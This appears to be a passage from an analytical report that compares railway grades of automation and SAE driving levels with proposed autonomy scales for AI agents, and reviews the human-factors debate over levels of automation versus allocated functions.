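A remote driver loses much of what a driver in the cab can sense. A camera makes it harder to judge depth and speed. Without extra equipment, the driver can't feel the train brake, hear the wheels slip or smell a fire. Watching movement on a screen without feeling it can also cause nausea. Michel and colleagues observed nine drivers at work, for about an hour and a half each, to find out what information a remote desk would have to provide.

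Remote driving is hard to place in the IEC table. A person is responsible for acceleration and braking, so the entry should be X, as it is for a train with a driver at GOA1. But there may be nobody on board who can operate the train, as at GOA4. Separate columns for staff on the train and staff elsewhere would solve this, though the table would also need to show when the work passes from one to the other.

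Osborne and Hawkins record that moment with a "reduced" ODM, which sets out the narrower conditions under which a system may continue after a fault or a change in its surroundings, such as heavy rain. If it can't continue safely even under those conditions, it has to hand over to a person or carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk.

Other transitions take years. Hiraguri and Fujita report that JR Kyushu ran automatic trains on the Kashii Line at GOA2, with a licensed driver aboard, from the end of 2020 to prepare for GOA2.5. *Operation Modes and Index Requirements of Fully Automatic Operation Lines* proposes moving to unattended trains in stages, with performance targets for the line at each stage. The grade alone doesn't show whether a driver is permanent or is there only while the railway gathers evidence for removing the post.

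### The quality behind an S

Suppose one obstacle detection system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours of operation and another fails once in 100 million. Both would get an S, though perhaps only the second would pass the railway's own risk analysis.

The Kashii Line shows how much the equipment can differ. Most automated lines in Japan use a protection system called ATC, which sends the train information continuously. Because ATC provides the protection, the system that drives the train doesn't have to be safety-related. More than 90% of Japan's railways use a cheaper system, ATS, which sends information only when a train passes a beacon, so a signal change may not immediately reach a train between beacons. The Kashii Line's version of ATS also doesn't check the train's speed as it starts from a standstill.

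Replacing ATS with ATC would have been very expensive, so the engineers made the automatic driving system fail-safe, meaning a fault leaves it in a safe state. It took over some of the safety work, including checking speed from a standstill, so the Kashii design is an exception to the usual separation between protection and operation. The automatic driving system on an ATC line would need changes to be suitable here, yet Hiraguri and Fujita's table lists "System" for driving in both cases.

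A single figure for reliability can also be misleading. Hunter and colleagues (2024) warn that average performance may hide rare situations in which a machine-learning system consistently does badly. For example, a detector could find 99.9% of all obstacles but miss every person lying on the track, if those people made up the other 0.1%.

Reliability figures for accidental faults don't cover deliberate attacks either. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) argues that at the higher grades, safety depends more on software, sensors and communications, so the railway has to assure their integrity.

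### Why a grade can afford to be brief

Most of these omissions are defensible because a grade has a narrower purpose. It lets a transport authority tell suppliers which functions the system must perform and which its own staff will be responsible for. Other standards and analyses deal with hazards, reliability and software. For example, Europe's Rail's *D31.1* (2026) develops models for driverless and remotely operated main-line trains using a process that conforms to EN 50716, a European standard for railway software.

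Including everything in the grade would also make it much less useful. If each of the five grades had separate versions for four types of line, three arrangements for breakdowns and four levels of reliability, there would be 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 versions, and few people would remember what they all meant.

MLIT's study group used the grades to sort the options, then added details that the grades leave out. It described three types of equipment for GOA2.5 and four types of line for GOA3 and GOA4. It also required automatic operation to be at least as safe as existing operation on the same line or, for a new line, on a line with similar surroundings.

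The defence is weaker where those other standards are missing. The *Milestone Determination* paper cites research by Peleska and colleagues, who found that European rail standards offer no concrete route to approval for machine-learning components in autonomous train control. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) had already concluded that rail regulation wasn't ready for higher levels of autonomy. An authority could order a GOA4 main-line train today, but no established standard sets out how the supplier should prove that a machine-learning obstacle detector is safe.

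GOA2.5 is a different kind of problem because the grades are supposed to record responsibility. The IEC table shows that a person must watch the track, but not whether that person must be able to drive the train. In Japan, that determined whether every train needed a licensed driver.

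## How do current taxonomies grade the autonomy of AI agents?

AI agents have no equivalent of the IEC grades. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed several competing scales, mostly with five or six levels. "Level 4" can mean that a person approves every consequential action or that nobody does, depending on the scale. Several scales borrow from the standard for automated cars.

### The driving levels

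SAE International, an association of engineers, published the latest edition of SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in 2026. The taxonomy has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive). It defines them by the roles that the human, the automated system and the rest of the vehicle play in moment-to-moment driving and in the "fallback", the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. Because the levels allocate functions, they fit easily into a function table.

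| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control steering and speed | Driver | Driver does one, system the other | System | System | System | System |
| Watch the road and respond | Driver | Driver | Driver | System | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Driver | Driver | Person on standby | System | System |
| Conditions | Not applicable | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | All that a human could drive in |

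According to SAE International (2016), the system at levels 1 and 2 also does a small part of the monitoring, limited to the movements it controls. At level 3, the person can stop monitoring but must take over driving after an alert or an obvious malfunction.

As in the rail grades, the functions pass to the system in a fixed order. Levels 4 and 5 have the same entries in the first three rows and differ only in the conditions. The rail grades don't record conditions.

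The entries describe what people are supposed to do. In the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. According to a chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people using level 1 and 2 features are driving even with their feet off the pedals. The level also applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town.

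SAE's levels leave out systems that intervene only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, because they don't change the driver's role. Railway grades do count protection, which separates GOA1 from GOA0. A sandbox that blocks an agent's forbidden commands is similar protection, and by SAE's reasoning it probably wouldn't affect the agent's level.

SAE's definition of driving also excludes planning the trip, so the driving table has no row for it. This hardly matters for a car, since the passenger chooses the destination, but planning is a large part of an AI agent's job.

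The 2026 edition changed the short descriptions of the levels to make the differences clearer. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, with the driver supervising continually and intervening when needed. The new description is almost as specific as a column of the function table, while the old one relied on a vague adjective, as several of the AI scales still do.

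### Adapting the driving levels to agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Lassiter and Bent summarise the result:

| Level | What the agent does by itself | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restricted | A single task | Directly oversees the other tasks |
| 2. Partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
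| 3. Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| 4. High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
| 5. Full | All tasks | Nothing |

Levels 2 and 4 retain the fallback and the conditions. But the first three levels depend mostly on how many tasks the software does, and that number depends on how someone divides up the work. In the earlier example of updating a website, software that writes and tests a change does most of the tasks, two out of three. If releasing the change is counted as three tasks (choosing a time, backing up the site and uploading the files), the same software does only two out of five.

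Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's autonomy separately from its generality and the complexity of its goals, because autonomy alone doesn't fully describe an agent. Their generality scale runs from mastering a single task to the full range of human cognitive work. A chess program that plays online unattended could have high autonomy and the lowest generality.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) stays closer to the original. Its six levels grade how far an agent can make decisions independently of a human teammate. A level 3 surgical robot can stitch a wound by itself but falls back on the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A level 4 warehouse robot runs a fenced facility by itself, though supervisors can override it, and the fence limits its operating conditions.

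Mirsky focuses mainly on when an AI should refuse an instruction, and compares the AI to a guide dog. A dog that won't cross a dangerous road disobeys at level 2, and one that pulls its owner around an obstacle is at level 3. The same dog could do both on one walk, which suggests that the level describes an action better than it describes the dog.

### Roles for the AI and roles for the user

In two other scales, each level has a named role. Morris and colleagues named the AI's role in a 2023 paper on levels of artificial general intelligence, and Feng and colleagues named the user's.

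| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

Morris's and Feng's taxonomies are easy to confuse. Both use the word "consultant", but at Morris's level 2 a person consults the AI, while at Feng's level 3 the AI consults a person. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, so most of today's agents wouldn't count.

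The Morris scale is part of a larger scheme for measuring progress in AI, and its higher levels become available as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues argue instead that developers can choose the level. They give the example of an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI, using the same model and tools at all five levels. At level 3, it might ask the user what the final report should be like. At level 4, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

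They also list the controls that developers must provide at each level. Their example systems date from June 2025.

| User's role | Required controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User manages the planning, and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other and see shared progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | User can give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research |
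| 4. Approver | Agent seeks approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can adjust | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5. Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

This list is more practical than anything in SAE J3016, which imposes no requirements on the systems it classifies. It also shows that users can lose controls when an agent moves up a level. At level 2 the user can take over the agent's work at any point. At level 3 the user may be unable to, and at level 5 the user can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

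Levels 1 and 4 both involve user approval, which makes some agents hard to place. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent plans the work itself, as at level 4, but the user has to approve most actions, as at level 1. Feng and colleagues say that an agent required to consult its user before every action has low autonomy, so they might favour a lower level, but their definitions don't determine which level applies.

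### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The autonomy case is an argument, with evidence, that the agent doesn't go above a particular level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

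A certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for editing databases, for example, the certificate would need renewing. Other developers could use certificates to decide which agents to combine. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might hardly communicate and be difficult to steer.

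To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen score, it would be at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user would give approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reached that score. The agent's level would correspond to the least user involvement it needed to pass.

This test seems to mix autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues otherwise separate carefully. An agent might fail without a user because its developer made it wait for approval, or because it isn't capable enough to finish alone. Either would lower its level, but only the first is a design decision about autonomy.

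Some AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds by whether a model can complete a task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to do this may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

### What a person approves

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) bases its autonomy levels on what a person has to approve. Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and presents the scale as a draft for discussion.

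| Level | What a person approves or does |
|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Performs every action, with the AI only advising |
| 1. Assisted | Approves each action |
| 2. Supervised | Approves a plan or batch of actions |
| 3. Conditional | Sets boundaries and handles cases outside them |
| 4. High autonomy | Watches for anomalies and intervenes |
| 5. Full autonomy | Gives only strategic oversight, while the AI can set its own goals |

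A level 3 agent might approve expenses up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a person. Reavis says software must enforce such limits, because a written policy is meaningless if the agent can still reach the systems it is supposed to avoid. More senior people would authorise the higher levels, from a business owner at level 1 to executives at level 4. Reavis doesn't think any business should use level 5 today.

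The Allowed Autonomy Level of Zheng and colleagues also grades how much autonomy an agent is permitted, from A1 to A5. The agent's capability, which reviewers rate from C1 to C5, sets the upper limit.

At A1 the agent performs single tasks when a person calls it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it carries out whole workflows under supervision. At A4 people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual actions, and at A5 they set only policies. The taxonomy's nicknames for the human role run from "hands on" at A1 through "eyes on" at A3 to "mind off" at A5.

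A3 covers a wide range. An agent's actions at this level must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the damage. An agent that waits for approval at every step and one that freely makes reversible changes could therefore both be at A3, though supervising them would feel very different.

### Reach and reversibility

An agent that can only read public web pages is less worrying than one that can make payments, even if neither asks for approval. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore use two scales. Their autonomy scale adapts Feng's. Their "agency" scale covers what the agent can reach and how easily someone could undo its actions:

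1. It works only with the material a person gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting a final document or making a payment.

In this scheme, reversibility depends on the action, regardless of who approved it. A payment is just as hard to recover when a person has signed it off. But developers can change the action itself, for example from level 5 to level 4 by having the agent write to a draft record that someone later finalises.

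Safin and Balta think the two scales constrain each other. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so it needs a narrower reach to be reliable enough. This seems right as a general rule, but their curves for acceptable combinations are only sketches, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the curves on real deployments.

One of Safin and Balta's examples shows how debatable the ratings can be. A public-sector organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. They rate the emails as reversible because the recipients can correct mistakes. That reasoning holds for a misdirected receipt, but if the document contains someone's private information, sending it back doesn't undo the disclosure.

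They also redefined one of the levels they borrowed. Their observer can intervene, while Feng's observer can only switch the agent off. People could therefore have quite different powers over two agents with "level 5 autonomy".

### How much of the driving table survived

None of the AI scales keeps all four rows of the driving table as separate entries. This is roughly what each one retains:

| Scale | Who does the work | Who watches | Fallback | Conditions |
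|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | As a count of tasks | Partly | Yes | At level 4 |
| Mirsky | Yes | No | Yes | At levels 3 to 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | At level 5 | Yes, below level 5 | In the certificate only |
| Reavis | Yes | Mainly at level 4 | Yes | As boundaries at level 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | At A3 | At A4 | As constraints at A4 and A5 |
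| Safin and Balta | Yes | At level 5 | Yes | Partly, through limits on tools |

The agent scales differ most from the driving table in who does the monitoring. In the driving table, the system takes over monitoring from the driver at level 3 and keeps it at higher levels. In Reavis's scale, human monitoring matters most at level 4, because it replaces approval. Zheng and colleagues place human monitoring at A3, and at A4 people stop supervising individual steps. A reader therefore can't tell from "level 4" alone whether anyone is supposed to be monitoring an agent.

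The AI scales also include planning and approval, which are unnecessary in SAE's scale. Nobody could approve each turn of a steering wheel in time, but a coding agent can wait for hours for permission to delete a file.

### One agent under three schemes

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent at ExxonMobil in enough detail to compare how the scales would grade it. The agent finds and fills gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to do this, a supervising agent directs one sub-agent to find the gaps, another to search the logs for the cause, and a third to start a job that fills in the missing data. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can step in or reverse them.

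The company itself rates the agent A3. The other two ratings here follow from the published definitions.

| Scheme | Level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 (of A1 to A5) | It carries out a workflow under supervision |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 (of 1 to 5) | It plans and works by itself until it needs approval |
| Reavis | 3 (of 0 to 5), or 1 for repair jobs | It investigates freely within limits, but a person approves the repairs |

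All three schemes describe the agent as doing the work while a person authorises the risky parts, but they rate its autonomy differently. If a company required a special review for anything above level 3, this agent would need one under Feng's scale but not under the other two. Approval defines Feng's level 4, whereas at Zheng's A4 nobody approves individual actions.

Each level also leaves out information. Feng's level doesn't show whether a person monitors the results, since an approver may do nothing between approval requests. A3 doesn't show which actions need approval, and Reavis's scale shows this only if the agent is assigned two levels.

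The differences grow if the agent only gives advice. Zheng and colleagues say the company could reasonably run the same system at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. This would lower the system by one level on their scale, but from 3 to 0 on Reavis's, because the AI no longer acts. On Feng's scale the level might rise, since an agent that investigates and reports has less to seek approval for. The level 5 agent in Feng's example only researches a question and writes a report.

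Safin and Balta's agency scale would capture the change from repairing data to recommending repairs, but the repair jobs are difficult to rate. Zheng and colleagues call them reversible, which suggests level 4. They also warn that an unsupervised job could corrupt other data without anyone noticing, which would be a reason to choose level 5, since people can't reverse damage they don't know about.

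### Can a system have a single level?

Reavis leaves open how to grade a system that deserves level 3 for some actions and level 1 for others. Reavis also asks whether an agent should drop to a lower level automatically during a security incident, and how to allow for both without making the scheme unwieldy.

Safin and Balta's document sorter operates at more than one autonomy level. If its confidence about where a document belongs falls below a threshold, it passes the document to an expert, which is level 4. Otherwise it sends the email by itself, which is level 5. Reporting only level 5 would leave out the expert, while level 4 alone would suggest that someone checks every email.

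SAE assigns the level to whichever feature is in use. This works for cars because a driver usually turns on a feature and leaves it on for a while. An AI agent may read a file, edit it and ask to publish it within a minute, so its level could change with every action. It would then be simpler to list the actions and who approves each one.

Reavis also acknowledges not knowing how an auditor would verify a claimed level, or whether three levels would work as well as six. Feng and colleagues say they don't know how to stop bored users from approving everything, or how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Zheng and colleagues say they still have to find out how consistently reviewers assign their levels.

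### Who uses the levels

Reavis estimated in January 2026, from surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations deploying agents had no formal way of classifying the agents' autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance has a risk assessment that counts autonomy as one of four factors, and Reavis hopes that defined levels would make those ratings less subjective. It is unclear how the levels would fit the European Union's AI Act, which classifies AI by risk.

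ExxonMobil has gone further than most by applying its two scales to two deployed systems, and it limited both to one level below what their capabilities would allow. One system helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas fields. It may only advise, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) built Feng's levels into a tool for rating an agent's risk. Users choose an autonomy level and then score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. A score of 3 on any dimension makes the agent high risk, and so does autonomy level 5. Levels 3 and 4 can only raise a borderline case from low to medium risk.

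In practice, Feng's levels may make little difference to an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues rate seven typical kinds of agent, and all seven would get the same tier if the tool ignored the levels. Level 5 agents already score 3 on autonomy, one of the twelve dimensions. A less autonomous agent can also be rated riskier than a more autonomous one. A decision-support system at level 1 or 2 is high risk because it may handle regulated data, while a level 3 agent that makes purchases is medium risk.

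Liu and colleagues seem to have misrated the purchasing agent. They score its authority to act as 1, the score for systems that only read or advise. Their scoring guide assigns 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, and a 3 would have made the purchasing agent high risk. They describe the scores as illustrative and acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently.

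## Should autonomy be described by levels or by allocated functions?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were arguing about levels of automation long before anyone tried to grade AI agents. Some defend levels, and others would rather record who performs each function. A third group thinks dividing work into functions is misleading. This objection would apply to both the rail table and the scales.

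### Lists and a scale from 1951

A 1951 report on air traffic control contains early versions of both approaches. Ten psychologists wrote it for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, described four possible roles for people, which amount to a rough scale:

- People only produce and maintain a fully automatic system.
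- People monitor an automatic system and take over in emergencies.
- People perform certain critical functions, and machines do most of the work.
- People remain in control, with better displays, computers and communications.

The same chapter compares the abilities of people and machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its eleven statements, which are roughly as follows:

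| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
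| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues warned that they couldn't foresee what machines might do later. Several entries on the left are now out of date, since an ordinary phone can recognise faces and store a library.

Fitts and colleagues also considered what job people would have if engineers took the lists literally and automated whatever machines do better. People who only watch an automatic system get bored, and may not understand the situation well enough to take over when it fails. The psychologists therefore wanted machines to monitor people, instead of the reverse. They noted that railways had long ago given people the job of moving traffic and machines most of the job of preventing collisions, which is roughly the arrangement at GOA1.

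### From one scale to four

The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlling undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished ten ways a person and a computer could share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out what the person has decided |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
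| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report |
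| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Up to level 4, the person makes the choice. At level 5 the person must approve the action, and at level 6 the person has a chance to veto it. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the system tells the person. A coding agent that proposes a command and waits for approval is at level 5 for that command.

A rating on this scale doesn't show who gathered the information behind the decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale with four, one for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each stage is rated from low to high, so a system has a profile of four ratings instead of a single level.

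Suppose, for example, that a system helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

| Stage | What happens | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Radar tracks every aircraft | High |
| Analyse it | Software predicts which paths will cross | High |
| Decide | Software selects a new heading, and the controller approves or rejects it | Medium (level 5) |
| Act | Software sends the approved heading to the aircraft | High |

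If the radar fails, the controller might have to type in positions that pilots report by voice. The decision would still be at level 5, but the profile would show that the automation of information gathering had dropped from high to low.

The disadvantage is that profiles, like function tables, don't form a ranking. A profile is close to a function table with four rows. But its rows are stages of handling information rather than pieces of work, so predicting a collision and predicting a late arrival would both come under "analyse".

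### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force recommended that the US Department of Defense (DoD) abandon levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, describes the armed services as spending significant time and money on competing definitions. The task force had reviewed many DoD-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful for design.

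One objection to levels was that a military system rarely has a single level. It performs several functions at once, some with a person closely involved and others without, and this division changes during a mission. A drone might take off automatically, follow a route between fixed points, and then need a person to replan when the target moves.

The division also depends on the user's rank. Software can do much of the steering for the operator of one drone, but a commander matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets was still doing that largely by hand. An "autonomous" drone could therefore save its operator a lot of work without helping the commander much.

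The task force also thought that levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how well people and computers worked together. Developers were treating levels as milestones, so they added whatever functions the next level required, even if the mission didn't need them. The task force blamed this for brittle systems that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings. It also said that talk of levels encouraged commanders to fear uncontrolled machines, although people supervise every autonomous system to some degree.

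The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with an explicit statement of which cognitive functions, such as planning or detecting faults, belong to people and which to computers. Designers would assign these functions for each phase of a mission and each rank of user. They would also examine trade-offs, such as that between performing very well in expected conditions and adapting to surprises.

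The argument that one system can have several levels at once is convincing. The evidence that levels led to bad designs is weaker, because it comes from the task force's observations rather than a comparison of projects that did and didn't use levels. The task force also accepted that Sheridan's scale was originally meant more modestly, as a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and it objected mostly to how others had used the scale.

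### Two meanings of autonomy

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) developed the task force's case. One of its four authors, David Woods, is listed as a task force member in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), so the article isn't an independent endorsement.

The article separates two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so serious. A machine with more self-directedness than self-sufficiency would have more freedom than it could handle.

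A single scale has no clear place for either machine. The distinction here is similar to the one between capability and autonomy, so a scale that grades only self-directedness avoids the problem. Several AI scales try to do this, but not always successfully.

Bradshaw and colleagues raise other objections that would still apply. Levels equate very different kinds of work, such as performing a task and coordinating with a team. They make activity look like a sequence when much of it happens at once. They also leave out context. A thermostat runs a home's heating without help, but it wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter.

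The remaining objections are that levels do little to help engineers design teamwork between people and machines, make machines understandable, or turn an analysis of people's work into software. These are reasonable objections to a design method, but a description of autonomy could be accurate without helping with any of these tasks.

### Handing over a function can change the work

In a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued against dividing work according to what people and machines do best. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) According to de Winter and Dodou, they rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Automating a task changes the work around it and creates new tasks, so an engineer can't move a function from one column of a function table to the other and assume everything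 else will stay the same.

Suppose a planner divides aerial surveillance into collecting images, examining them and passing on what matters. Using drones to collect the images can also change the other two functions. The Defense Science Board reports that the Predator, an American military drone, collected so much more data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it. Only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

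A function table might list "people" as examining images both before and after the change, even though analysts now had to find the important moments in far more footage. Other work grew too. The military had planned for 20 drone patrols and came to want 85, running day and night, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

Some of this extra work came from commanders wanting more coverage rather than from automation itself, but that is a common response to new technology. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace.

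Researchers who favour levels accept part of this argument. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Dekker and Woods went further, advising developers to ask how automation could become a good "team player" instead of asking who does what.

De Winter and Dodou defend the 1951 lists as a rough theory of which functions people have automated, rather than as instructions for engineers. They think the lists capture the main pattern, that people automate a function when a machine does it better. They accept that the lists ignore job satisfaction, social values and much else, but argue that a theory covering everything would be too complicated to be useful. This is a fair defence of a theory about past decisions, but it doesn't help a planner work out how many analysts the next drone will need.

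### The defence of levels

A journal's 2018 special issue on the dispute opened with a paper by David Kaber, who acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he still defended levels because they were "handy" and designers had nothing better.

Kaber wanted more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each one, including their performance, workload and situation awareness (how well they understand what is going on). *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) later gave levels a smaller role. Designers would use them early on to identify feasible ways of dividing the work between people and machines, then use other methods to study how the two interacted in a prototype.

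Mica Endsley's reply in the special issue also defended levels, but as one factor among several, alongside interface design. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, show a separate level for each function, and each level can change over time. This addresses much of the task force's complaint. For example, a drone could have a high level for navigation and a low one for choosing targets, and both could change during the mission.

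Endsley thinks the level matters because of what *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

An experiment she published with Esin Kiris in 1995 supports this. People worked under five arrangements, ranging from manual work to full automation, before the automation failed. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of automation in aviation, reports that full automation gave the worst results. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies and found a similar trade-off. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed.

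Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to skilled work. Only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. They report those four studies' results alongside their own study with licensed nuclear plant operators. The figures below are Kendall's tau, which compares the levels of automation within a study in pairs. Tau is 1 if results always improved with more automation, −1 if they always got worse, and 0 if there was no overall trend.

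| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel doing a task outside their expertise | −0.816 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No figure |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | 1 |

The predicted figures are positive for routine performance and negative for situation awareness. Only the pilots' results fit the first prediction, and no group's results fit the second. The nuclear operators had better situation awareness with more automation.

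This is a good reason to doubt that levels predict how skilled people will perform, but it doesn't show that levels have no effect. The method counts only statistically significant differences, so a zero may mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. Only the study of air traffic controllers has figures for how people coped when they had to resume manual control, the situation that worries Endsley most, and those figures were also zero.

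Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the four-stage model he had helped create, while proposing simplifications and additions. Sheridan was more pessimistic. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. If he is right, tables of allocated functions won't solve the design problem either.

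### Describing a system without designing one

Most of the evidence about performance is relevant to using levels in design. If levels can't be used to predict how well nuclear operators will work, an engineer shouldn't use them to choose between two control rooms. But "level 5" can still correctly describe a system in which a person approves each action, even if it can't be used to predict how well the person does so.

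The airlines' experience is stronger evidence against describing automation by levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had begun with rigidly defined levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately. A pilot might steer by hand while the throttle is automatic, or the reverse, and neither is clearly the higher level. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

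Endsley's version of levels can handle this because it rates each function separately. The result is a function table with levels in the cells, which could hold more information than the X and S of the rail table. For example, levels 1, 3 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale show whether a person does the work alone, chooses from a computer's suggestions or only approves them, which an X doesn't show.

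Jamieson and Skraaning warn that dividing levels by stage, function and circumstances leads towards describing each system individually and away from making general predictions. This is a serious problem for a theory of human performance, but it matters less to someone who only wants to record how a particular system works.

Dekker and Woods's argument also applies to description, but less strongly. People can still say who examines a drone's footage, even if nobody predicted how much footage there would be. But the argument is a reason to base a table of allocated functions on the work people actually do, and to redraw it after automating something. Just moving an entry in the old table could miss new work, such as deciding which footage to ignore.

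Neither a level nor an ordinary function table shows who could take over. This made Japan's GOA2.5 trains difficult to grade. Kaber summarises a proposal by Neelam Naikar to record who can do each piece of work, as well as who is doing it.

The useful amount of detail depends on the reader. Consumers are often confused about what automated cars can do, according to *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. It proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That would be enough for someone deciding whether to watch the road, but an engineer investigating a crash would also need to know which functions the car was performing.

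## Would a rail-style function table describe AI agents better?

At least two groups have considered something similar for AI. One looked at the rail grades but decided not to use them, and the other built its own levels from a short list of functions.

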